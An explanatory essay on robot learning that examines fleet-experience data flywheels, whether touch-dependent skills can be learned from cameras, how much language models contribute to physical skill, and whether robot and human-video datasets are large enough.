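Companies hope that robots will practise while doing ordinary work. Robots in shops and factories would record what they do, and these recordings would improve the policy they share. Better robots would attract more customers, and the additional robots in use would record more data. Physical Intelligence suggests that this experience could become the largest source of training data. In announcing *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AgiBot similarly describes deployment as a "closed-loop data flywheel".

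For this to work, more experience has to make the policy better, which isn't guaranteed. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot practised phone packing for the same length of time, but the size of the fleet varied:

| Robots practising | Success on two other robots |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. The researchers suspect that small fleets didn't collect enough different successes to cover the ways in which the policy failed. Choosing the right examples was as important as fleet size. When 16 robots practised and the policy trained equally on all their successes, without the search for relevant moments, it succeeded in only 64.2% of attempts, which is also worse than not practising. These results are the best evidence so far that a larger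 fleet can produce a better policy, but they also show that a company could deploy dozens of robots and learn nothing useful from them. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of robots matters or only the number of attempts.

The human work also has to grow more slowly than the fleet. Dropping corrections helps a great deal, because an expert can only watch so many robots. When stool assembly relied on corrections, success fell from 80% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. But someone still had to judge every attempt and reset the scene. A real job may do some of the resetting, since a factory line brings the next box whether or not the last attempt succeeded, but a person or a reliable program still has to judge the result.

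The recordings then have to get back to the company. One phone-packing attempt is about 1.6 gigabytes, so the 96 robots produced roughly 15 terabytes in a day, and they had a dedicated fast connection. Customers would also have to agree to send video of their homes and workplaces. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. The models could then be used in many more places, but this contributes to the flywheel only if what those robots learn improves the shared model.

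Experience must also be useful beyond the job that produced it. The fleet's phone-packing policy worked on robots that hadn't practised, but those robots were the same model as the ones that had, and they did the same task. Physical Intelligence's later general model, π0.7, matched the specialist policies trained with RECAP, which is some evidence that a general model can learn what specialists have learned. But none of these studies shows that practice at one job makes a robot much better at learning a different one.

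The longest fleet experiment here lasted about a working day, and researchers decided how many robots took part. Such experiments can show whether experience improves a policy, and it often does, but not whether the improvement brings in more customers and more robots, which would make the process self-reinforcing.

As robots improve, they also make fewer mistakes to learn from. At the starting success rate of 79.2%, a fleet making 9,834 attempts a day would fail about 2,050 times. At 98.3%, it would fail about 170 times. A fleet that keeps packing the same phones will learn less and less from each day's work, so continued improvement depends on sending the robots to new places and giving them new tasks.

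## Can skills that depend on touch be learned from cameras?

Many of the robots described so far learned from camera images and joint readings, with no sense of touch. Some can still turn a key or plug in a cable, which people do largely by feel. A camera can't measure how hard a finger presses or how slippery a surface is, so how do these robots manage, and how much better would they do with touch?

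### The friction limit

Touch sensors measure what happens where a finger meets an object. *TacVLA* (2026), which describes a robot policy that uses them, lists pressure, sideways force, the local shape of the surface and the first signs of slipping. These readings can show when contact begins or that a part is slightly out of line with its slot.

Slipping shows most clearly what a camera misses. An object held between finger and thumb stays put as long as

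F_L ≤ μF_G.

F_L is the sideways force pulling the object across the skin, which equals the object's weight if the hand holds it still. F_G is the grip force, the total force of the finger and thumb pressing on the object. The coefficient of friction, μ, depends on both surfaces. The object slips if the grip force falls below F_L/μ.

Devecioğlu, Ruhi and colleagues (2026), in *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation*, measured μ for fingertips on a glass plate. It averaged 1.18, but fell to 0.88 when the plate vibrated 33,000 times a second, which lifted the skin very slightly off the glass. With those values, holding an object that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) takes a grip of at least

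3/1.18 ≈ 2.5 newtons on the still glass, and

3/0.88 ≈ 3.4 newtons on the vibrating glass.

The glass looks the same whether it is still or vibrating. People usually grip only 10% to 20% harder than they need to, according to *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*. Someone holding the still glass with a 20% margin would grip it with about 3.05 newtons, so the glass would start to slip when the vibration began.

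A camera doesn't directly show friction (μ) or grip force (F_G). If the fingers and the object are both hard, squeezing twice as hard barely changes the picture. The camera can show a slip only once the object is moving. People start to correct a slip about 80 milliseconds after it begins, and in that time an object in free fall drops 3 centimetres. GR00T 2 Turbo, a small version of NVIDIA's latest robot model that runs on a humanoid's own computer, takes 124 milliseconds for each prediction, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). In that time the object would fall 7.5 centimetres. A robot can control its grip with a faster loop, but only if that loop receives a signal to react to.

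Squeezing harder would prevent most slips, but a very firm grip damages fragile objects and makes it difficult to turn something in the hand, for robots as well as people. In people, it also tires the muscles.

### What people lose when their fingers are numb

Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, tested how well people handle objects by sight when their fingers are numb. A surgeon numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of 11 volunteers, who then moved metal pegs between a tray and a row of holes only half a millimetre wider than the pegs. All of them completed the task, but they were slower and controlled their force less well. Six of them also did the task after injections of salt water, which didn't have the same effect.

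Numbing the fingers also changed how the volunteers used their eyes. In the first group of five, their gaze led the hand by about 159 milliseconds when they placed pegs normally, but by only 73 milliseconds when their fingers were numb. With numb fingers, they also watched the hand more closely, even when it was empty. Vision made up for some of the missing touch, but this left the volunteers less free to look ahead to the next movement.

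Studies have found different effects of numb fingers on grip force. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* reviews experiments in which people with numb fingers gripped much too hard and adjusted poorly to slippery surfaces. In *Role of Tactile Noise in the Control of Digit Normal Force*, just covering a finger with a rubber thimble made it press harder. But in *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as they had before their fingers were numbed. Earlier studies had used lighter objects, and these people may have relied on sensation from the rest of the hand and forearm. People with numb fingertips can still feel the pull on their muscles and tendons, so these experiments don't show what people could do with vision alone.

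### Brooks's case against learning from video

Roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies were training humanoids on the wrong data. One of his examples is a pair of videos of a woman lighting a match. She normally takes seven seconds, but with numb fingertips she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Brooks argues from the history of machine learning, in which systems that supposedly learned from raw data relied heavily on engineers who knew how to prepare it. Speech recognition software splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone engineering. Image networks look for the same local patterns all over a picture, an idea borrowed from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already cut into words and pieces of words. Brooks concludes that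 touch will need equally careful preparation. The history is fair, but some of the existing methods may carry over. GelSight and similar sensors use a small camera to film a soft pad from the inside as objects press into it, so their readings are images, which networks built for images can process.

Brooks next points out that people have no tradition of recording, transmitting and replaying touch, as they do with sound and pictures. This is still largely true. But a robot only needs a recording that helps it choose its actions, even if the recording wouldn't feel right to a person. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that makes such recordings. The movements of the wearer's gloved hand drive a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. Sensors in the robot hand record each contact, and the wearer feels resistance at the finger joints but nothing on the skin.

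He then argues that human dexterity depends on a very rich sense of touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. The numbing experiments support him, although the volunteers with the pegs did finish the task. The bigger weakness is that his evidence is about people, and a robot might do the same job another way, as Brooks's own warehouse robots do by using wheels instead of legs.

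Brooks mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people at work. He is right that such video contains no force measurements, but developers usually add teleoperated demonstrations later, and these can contain some information about force, as ALOHA's did.

Finally, he argues that robots learn to react to their current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some robots now have a separate planner. GR00T 2 assembled each of three toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts with a planner, and in 71 to 84 without one, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). But the planner is slow. When the robot sorted rubbish, it waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, and it had no touch readings for adjusting the plan.

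Brooks expected humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable. It is too early to judge that forecast, but lighting a match, his example of a skill that depends on touch, now looks like a poor one. About a year after his forecast, NVIDIA's robots lit matches using GR00T 2, which takes no direct touch data. That doesn't show that robots can light matches as quickly or reliably as people.

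### How robots get by without touch sensors

Physical Intelligence's robot used a key in the Robot Olympics, although keys and connectors had seemed to need touch because the last few millimetres of insertion are hard to see. GR00T 2, working with its planner, plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts and five chargers into sockets in all 20. If success on each cable were independent, a 95% success rate for all five would mean about 99% for each one.

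Cameras can record some effects of force. A wrist-mounted camera may show a plug tilting, a cable bending or a sponge flattening. This helps most with soft objects, because hard ones hardly change shape before something slips or breaks.

A robot can get more information about force from its motors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes electric motors, developed by Sangbae Kim at MIT, whose current is closely proportional to the force they produce. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says they let engineers leave out dedicated force sensors. In the friction formula, motor current helps to estimate F_G but not μ, so the robot still has to guess how slippery the object is, or grip it hard enough for that not to matter.

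Robots can also make force less critical by giving way when they hit something. For more than 40 years, engineers have programmed arms to behave as if they had a spring attached, so that

force = stiffness × position error.

Suppose a robot drawing on a whiteboard misjudges the distance by 5 millimetres. If the imaginary spring has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the pen presses on the board with 50 newtons, enough to crush the tip. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 1 newton. The arm can be soft towards the board and stiff along it, so the lines stay accurate.

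A robot can also work around a lack of touch by moving slowly. Agrawal compares this to moving a chair with a car, which works if the driver creeps forward and watches where the chair goes. Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves gracefully when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

A robot can also try again when it fails. In an NVIDIA experiment that included seating graphics cards in their slots, robots succeeded 99% of the time when they had up to eight attempts at each step, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. If the attempts were independent, each would need only a 44% chance of success, though they weren't quite independent because each retry took account of the last failure. Retrying works when a graphics card fails to click in, but not when a failed attempt can break the object, as with an egg.

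Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far robots could get without sensors other than cameras. Kuindersma agrees that many useful tasks don't need force control, but he thinks a useful, autonomous humanoid will need it.

### Where missing touch still shows

Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge GR00T 2 sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw left half-turned. A standard 4-millimetre screw advances 0.7 millimetres with each turn, so if it stops half a turn short, its head sits only 0.35 millimetres too high, which is easy to miss in a camera image. A person turning the screwdriver would feel that the resistance had never risen sharply, as it does when a screw tightens.

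According to the same account, a humanoid running GR00T 2 succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a spill with a towel under its foot. Judging how hard to press may be part of the difficulty, but the robot also has to balance on the other leg.

*Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) points out that missing touch should matter most when the fingers hide the object or when friction and softness aren't visible. Both problems arise when a hand reaches into a bag. An error like the half-turned screw can also spoil the training data. A person or program that judges an attempt by its final image may count a loose screw as a success, and the robot will then learn to leave screws loose.

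### Does adding touch help?

The best test would train the same policy on the same task with and without touch. One of the closest examples is VT-Refine, an NVIDIA method for assembling parts with two arms. The policy learned from 30 real demonstrations, then practised by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the workspace. According to the AI-generated summary in NVIDIA's *R²D²*, this practice improved real-world success by about 20% with cameras alone and about 40% with cameras and touch. These figures suggest that the robot gained more from practice when it had touch, but they don't give the final success rate of either version.

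Other experiments compare a new touch-equipped model with existing ones, so design differences other than touch can also affect the results. *Feeling the Unexpected* reports success rates of up to 86.7% on five tasks and an average improvement of 34.6% over its comparison models. Its system changes how strongly touch influences the robot in different phases of a task, which is close to Brooks's idea of touch adjusting a plan. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) reports 95% average success on four real tasks. Its model still performed well when the researchers made it harder for the model to see, which is good evidence that touch can stand in for missing visual information.

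The gains depend heavily on how a model uses touch. A robot policy's image-and-text model has usually not been trained on touch readings, and a few dozen demonstrations may not be enough to teach it what they mean. *SimpleTouch* (2026) notes a common concern that adding touch at this stage will help little or even lower the success rate. Its method starts with a network already trained on touch readings, then trains the policy to predict future readings as well as actions. With 50 demonstrations per task, it averaged 77.5% on six tasks from the UniVTAC benchmark, while two rivals scored 66.7% and 45.2%. The rivals also appear to use touch, so the gap probably comes more from how the method uses touch than from having touch data at all.

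*VTAM* (2026) adds touch to a world-action model and trains it to predict upcoming touch readings. The model succeeded in 83.4% of attempts at eight UniVTAC tasks, compared with at most 48.0% for other models that also had no earlier training on touch. Predicting touch may help for the same reason that predicting video does, which is that the model has to learn the effects of its actions.

### Why there is so little touch data

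A touch sensor's soft surface wears because it rubs against everything the hand picks up. A worn or replaced pad may give different readings from the one the policy trained on. Brooks says nobody has yet built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, and a layer of delicate sensors makes that harder. One response is to make the sensing skin easy to replace. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a "plug-and-play" skin called AnySkin.

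Robot hands also differ in what they measure. One has a camera behind a gel pad, another detects changes in a magnetic field, and a third has a grid of pressure sensors. Any robot arm can use an instruction to move 6 centimetres forward, but a reading from one kind of touch sensor can't stand in for a reading from another. AnyTouch, also in the survey, is a single model trained on several camera-based touch sensors, but it doesn't cover the magnetic and pressure types.

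These differences make it hard to pool recordings. *VTAM* describes robot data that combines vision and touch as costly, and TacAura, a dataset released with *τ* (2026), covers just four tasks. GR00T 2, by comparison, was trained on more than 400,000 hours of video from head-worn cameras.

Better hardware won't solve this by itself. NVIDIA's reference humanoid for researchers has five-fingered Sharpa hands with touch sensors, according to *I Am GR00T*. GR00T 2's training data included recordings from Sharpa hands, but the model doesn't take touch readings as input. Adding touch later may mean recording many tasks again, because software can't recover most forces that weren't measured.

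## How much does a text-trained model contribute to physical skill?

Many robot policies start from a model trained on text and captioned pictures, even though words are a poor way to describe how hard to grip a bottle cap. Developers also use language models to plan a robot's work and write software for it. All of this can raise a robot's success rate without improving how it moves, for example by helping it interpret requests more accurately or try again after dropping something.

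### Understanding the request

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was an early vision-language-action model. Its developers took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on a mixture of web data and robot recordings. They wrote each robot action as a short string of numbers so that the model could produce movements in the same way as words. The robot could then follow commands involving ideas that its robot data had never covered. For example, when it had to choose an improvised hammer, it picked a rock. But the developers reported that the robot learned no new movements from the web data, only new uses for the movements in its robot data.

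A test of NVIDIA's humanoid models shows how different these two abilities are. The robot had two fruits in front of it and had to put a named one on a plate. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1 followed the instruction 46.6% of the time, about as often as if it had picked a fruit at random. Its successor, GR00T N1.5, did so 93.3% of the time, and overall success rose from 43.3% to 83.0%. If every success involved the right fruit, the robot's success rate after choosing correctly was

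43.3/46.6 ≈ 93% for N1, and

83.0/93.3 ≈ 89% for N1.5.

So the newer model was no better at moving fruit. Nearly all of the improvement came from following the instruction.

Robot policies that include a pretrained language model still often misinterpret instructions. Azzolini, Bjorck and Blukis wrote that one such policy, GR00T N1.6, still had difficulty following instructions across many tasks. Describing each step of the training recordings in more detail helped, but not enough for the model to handle new tasks reliably.

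Image-and-text training alone also contributes little to a robot's skill at movement. In Physical Intelligence's attempt at the Robot Olympics, the model without earlier robot training never completed a chore.

### A planner above the policy

A language model can also supervise a policy. When GR00T 2 assembled toys from scattered parts, a reasoning model acted as the planner: it split the job into steps, tracked the robot's progress and chose what to do next. The planner raised the success rate from 71–84%, depending on the toy, to 97–98%. A previously fine-tuned policy working alone succeeded 23% to 69% of the time, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*.

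The planner therefore eliminated most of the remaining failures, although the model moving the arms was the same. Retrying could explain a gain of this size. Suppose a robot has a 71% chance of success, each failure leaves the parts usable, and the planner allows up to three independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.29³ ≈ 97.6%.

If each attempt succeeds 84% of the time, two attempts would be enough to reach 97.4%. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from retries and how much from choosing a better order of steps, but neither would require the robot to handle the parts more skilfully.

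The planner can also mark on the camera image where to grasp an object and where to put it. When it did, success on short moving tasks rose from 40% to 92% on a robot with simple grippers, and from 30% to 70% on one with jointed hands. This suggests that in many of the earlier failures, the robot could make the movement but made it in the wrong place.

In the rubbish-sorting test, the robot waited an average of seven seconds each time. The reports don't give a waiting time for the toys. At seven seconds per wait, a job with 20 waits would leave the robot standing still for about 2 minutes 20 seconds. A seven-second wait may be acceptable when the robot is choosing which part to pick up next, but it is far too long when an object is slipping.

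### Telling the model how well to do it

Language can also describe how someone performed a task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used such descriptions to train Physical Intelligence's general-purpose model on recordings of very mixed quality. Earlier models in the series had received only a short command with each recording. For π0.7, the researchers added the current step, such as "open the fridge door", the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. A quarter of the training examples also included *subgoal images*, pictures of what the robot's cameras should see a little later. The researchers randomly left out some of this information during training, so the finished model can work with whatever parts it receives.

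Without such labels, a policy that trains on both careful and careless folding may learn something in between. With them, it can learn the difference, and the operator can then ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than most of the recordings. RECAP's "Advantage: positive" label works in much the same way. Ai and colleagues tested the idea by training models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of their laundry recordings. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but could decline when the labels were left out.

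A single π0.7 model performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it completed more boxes and more of the hardest laundry items per hour. But its training data included recordings of those specialists practising, and it did worse when trained without recordings of robots working autonomously. The "quality 5" label became useful because people had scored thousands of attempts, since text from the web can't have taught the model what a quality-5 fold involves.

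At run time, a separate image model with 14 billion parameters can draw the subgoals as pictures. These can show exactly where the gripper should hold a sleeve, a detail that an instruction to fold the sleeve leaves out. Drawing a set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds even on four H100 chips, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

These pictures helped in the most impressive test, in which π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms called UR5e. Nobody had recorded these arms folding laundry, and most of the folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert teleoperators, trying the task on these arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. They had an average of 375 hours' experience, mostly on other robots, and made three attempts each without a warm-up. (Exactly 30 attempts, each scored as a success or failure, can't give 80.6%,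 though 25 successes in 31 would.) With so few attempts, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the robot could be noticeably better or worse than the experts.

On the smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot body to another, but language probably contributed little. The model had learned folding from robot data, and the subgoal images gave it further hints about where to grasp.

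### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

Language played a larger part when π0.7 had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the researchers had collected no demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job when it received just the overall command. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer.

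The researchers also automated the coaching by training a second model on the instructions from several coached attempts. On five new tasks, π0.7 did roughly as well with this automatic coach as with a live one. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot through the tasks, so the only new training data was a record of which instruction to give when.

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, described an early air-fryer experiment with a 5% success rate, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The success rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. These figures come from an interview that doesn't give the number of attempts, and the paper doesn't report them. But if only the wording changed, the robot must already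 have been able to make nearly all the necessary movements.

π0.7 could carry out each instruction but didn't know which one came next, the opposite of Ryle's chess pupil, who could recite every maxim but couldn't apply them. Coaching works only if the robot can already carry out each instruction. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says π0.7 can't simply be told to make toast, but it usually works pretty well if someone explains which part of the toaster to open and which button to push. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

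### Recombining skills or recalling an example?

Physical Intelligence presents the air-fryer task as an early sign of *compositional generalization*, the ability to combine familiar skills in a new way. The company searched its training data and found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from the public DROID dataset. It says these look quite different from what π0.7 did.

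The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to opening the drawer and putting in a sweet potato. The model may therefore have recalled a similar example, much as a language model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

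The bottle video weakens the claim that the task was new, since it shows the right actions in the right order. But it shows them on a different robot, so π0.7 couldn't simply replay the recording and had to find suitable movements for its own arms. It is unclear how much of the task the model could have done without that video.

One of Ai and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. They removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. This shows that variety helps, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the most varied recordings are also the most likely to include close matches to an unusual task. A better test would remove every air-fryer recording, retrain the model and coach it through the same task.

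Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" what it has seen, but they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization and that the practical consequences are similar either way. That is true for someone who only wants a sweet potato cooked, but the distinction matters more to someone who needs to know whether coaching will work on an appliance that appears nowhere in the training data. Shi says it is very hard to tell where the model's knowledge comes from, or where it will succeed or fail.

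### Writing rewards and code

Language models can also help from outside the policy. In *Code as Policies* (2023), a language model wrote short programs that called existing functions for recognizing objects and moving the arm. Eureka (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for reinforcement learning. It trained policies in simulation with several candidate rewards, then used GPT-4 to revise the rewards based on the results. Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks and helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen.

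Having GPT-4 write the reward replaces some of the work that Xu and colleagues did when they adjusted the reward for opening a jar. For pen spinning, GPT-4 only had to write a score that rose as the spinning improved. The policy found the right finger movements through practice, so GPT-4 didn't have to supply them.

By late 2026, such work had become a major theme in robotics. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the rise of "agentic robotics", in which leading AI agents write readable code for physical robots. NVIDIA also used AI agents to build simulated copies of real workspaces, including the objects' physical properties, from videos, photographs and 3D scans. It then compared 14 robot control policies on 25 tasks, in simulation and in reality. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.92, so the copies, like DreamDojo, were useful for ranking policies.

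### What text can supply

Language models can use general knowledge to infer many of the steps that nobody wrote down, and a coach can supply the rest. The models can also name objects, judge progress and indicate when to try again.

Words describe movements only coarsely, and this limitation is harder to overcome with text alone. The planner did better when it could mark a grasp point, and π0.7 folded better with pictures of the next step. General-purpose models can work out some rough movements on their own. GPT-6 Astra nested cups this way, but it never succeeded with the bottle cap.

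None of these experiments shows text supplying the continuous adjustments that make a movement work. NVIDIA argues that an image-and-text model learns to describe the world but not to predict how it will change, so it now builds policies on video models. Even these policies benefit greatly from a little robot data. Infobae reports that GR00T 2 averaged 40% success across 50 tasks with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. NVIDIA had chosen tasks on which five demonstrations already gave more than 80% success, so other tasks may improve less. But for these tasks, less than three minutes of recorded movement provided much of what the written instruction had left out.

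## Is there enough data, and how fast is it growing?

The amount of recorded robot work is still tiny compared with the text used to train language models, and the amount used to train the leading published robot models has only about doubled in two years. Video of people at work has grown much faster and reached a million hours in 2026. How much this eases the shortage depends on how much a robot can learn from an hour of that video, which varies with the recording and the task.

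### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics* by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. If robots kept producing one year of data per year, they would take another 100,000 years to match the vision-language model's training data.

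Goldberg doesn't give a word count or a reading speed, and in a UC Berkeley News interview published in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes the calculation as covering text alone. But we can work backwards. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, makes a similar estimate using 300 words a minute and 1.3 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per word. Someone reading at that speed for 100,000 years without sleeping would get through

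100,000 × 525,960 minutes × 300 ≈ 16 trillion words,

or about 20 trillion tokens, which is a believable amount of training text for a large model. Sawtell-Rickson's own answer is only 20,000 years, because it is based on far fewer tokens, about 2 trillion. Estimates of this kind can easily differ by a factor of five or ten.

In hours, Goldberg's figure is

100,000 × 8,766 ≈ 877 million hours.

This is a good measure of how much text there is, but a robot may need more or less than an hour of data for every hour of that reading. Goldberg thinks robots will need more, because controlling a body is more complex than producing text.

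### Goldberg's case for engineering

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't expect them within ten years. Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work gives at most eight hours of data. He considers simulation unreliable for handling objects, and says nobody can recover precise finger movements from ordinary video.

Goldberg's preferred source of data is robots that do paid work and record it. But customers won't buy robots that work badly, and the data that would make them work well doesn't exist yet. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering. In a package-sorting robot, for example, a neural network might choose where to grip a parcel, while one program uses geometry to calculate the joint angles and another plans a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test, repair or replace each part separately,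 so the robot may become reliable enough to sell long before a single network could learn the whole job.

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, works this way. Its machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar* gives a consistent total of 200,000 hours, or about seven seconds per package. The total is about twenty times the size of the dataset Goldberg compares with text. He says the data also helped Ambi's robots learn to stack packages, but it would probably do little to help a robot fold a shirt. Ambi therefore shows that engineering can start data collection in a narrow trade, but not how useful that data will be in other trades.

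Goldberg's doubts about video have held up less well. Hand tracking is still imprecise, but it was good enough for pretraining in EgoScale and DYNA-2 because later training on robot demonstrations supplied the precision.

### How large the collections are

The table compares some of the largest collections with Goldberg's 877 million hours. The dates are those of the dataset or model announcement.

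| Route | Collection or model | Date | Hours | 877 million hours is larger by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data | π0 | 2024 | over 10,000 | 88,000 times |
| Robot data | LingBot-VLA | 2026 | about 20,000 | 44,000 times |
| Wearable devices | GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 3,200 times |
| Wearable devices | GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 1,800 times |
| Human video | Egocentric-100K | December 2025 | 100,405 | 8,700 times |
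| Human video | HumanNet | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 880 times |
| Human video | DYNA-2 | August 2026 | over 1,000,000 | 880 times |
| Human video | GR00T 2 | 2026 | over 400,000 | 2,200 times |

Robot data has grown slowest. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, reports that leading systems still use 10,000 to 20,000 hours, although Physical Intelligence says only that π∗0.6 used "tens of thousands". *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), from the same month, describes a model trained on 10,000 hours, no more than π0 used two years earlier. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. Companies may hold much more privately. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours of "real-world robotics data" in one year, but its collection also serves self-driving cars and drones.

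The total hours of data collected with Generalist's wearable devices nearly doubled in five months, but the pace of collection seems to have stayed fairly steady. Generalist was already adding more than 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and the increase of 230,000 hours by April works out at about 10,600 a week. At that rate, the next doubling would take nearly a year, and reaching 877 million hours would take about 1,600 years.

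Human video has grown fastest. Ego4D, a widely used collection of daily activities described in a 2022 paper, has 3,670 hours. HumanNet is about 270 times as large, so the biggest collections doubled in size roughly every six months for four years. The company Build AI expanded even faster, releasing 10,000 hours in November 2025, 100,000 in December and about a million in April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. The later collections in the table are about that size or smaller, so growth may have slowed since the spring.

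Another ten doublings would close the gap, which would take five years at one doubling every six months. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or 307 million hours, and most of it doesn't show hands at work. People would have to record most of the rest on purpose. Recording 100,000 years of video, or 877 million hours, would be a huge undertaking, but many people could record at once. If each wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 people could do it in one year.

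### Why the hours are not interchangeable

Teleoperation records a robot's exact commands, while software has to estimate movements in video from head-worn cameras. Wearable grippers fall between the two in accuracy, but *EgoLive* (2026) notes that they usually suit only one robot design and are hard to adapt to hands with fingers.

The amount of visual detail in an hour of human video varies widely between datasets. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* shows factory work filmed by one camera at 456 by 256 pixels and 30 frames a second. Based on the sample camera settings published with it, an object 1 centimetre wide and 40 centimetres away would be about 3.5 pixels across in the middle of the image. That is enough to see someone reach for a screw but probably not to see how their fingertips turn it. *EgoLive*, from the Chinese company JD, uses two cameras at 2,160 by 2,160 pixels and 60 frames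 a second, so each hour contains 160 times as many pixels. Its 1,680 hours contain more pixels than all of Egocentric-100K, though they show far fewer people.

Deng and Zhou (2026) gathered most of the video in *HumanNet* from the web. They searched video platforms with a growing list of keywords, then added existing datasets and some recordings of their own. Software removed duplicates, blurry footage and clips without meaningful human activity, then cut the rest into scenes. It also estimated hand and body movements and added written descriptions.

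The million hours include third-person video, and only some clips count as "robot-ready". To qualify, a clip must have usable tracking in more than 60% of its frames, and the software must transfer the person's movement to a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below 15 millimetres. A 15-millimetre error might not matter when reaching for a mug, but it is 30 times the clearance around the pegs in the experiment with numbed fingers.

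The number of hours of human video needed to match one hour of robot data is not fixed. In Deng and Zhou's own test, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of HumanNet video predicted robot actions about as well as one pretrained on 100 hours of robot data, a ratio of roughly ten to one. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, which drew on the same video collection, 5,000 hours of video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data. The two studies used different robot data and different models, and in both the ratio could change with the amount of data.

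Published totals can also overstate how much data is available. Ma and colleagues list a dataset called Xperience-10M at 10,000 hours, but *EgoLive* counted only 1,059 hours available to download in April 2026.

### Do robots need that much?

A robotics newsletter, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, argues that a large project could close the gap within a few years. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2 and about a tenth of what Goldberg's figure implies. It assumes that a robot camera records ten frames a second, each worth one useful token. One robot would then need about 6,300 years. The author multiplies this by ten, because robots often stand idle or repeat themselves, and rounds it up to 70,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulation for each robot-year and ten years of human video for each robot-year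 then reduce it to

70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

The last step is too generous. A robot-year plus ten simulated years plus ten years of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the project would take

70,000 / (1,000 × 21) ≈ 3.3 years.

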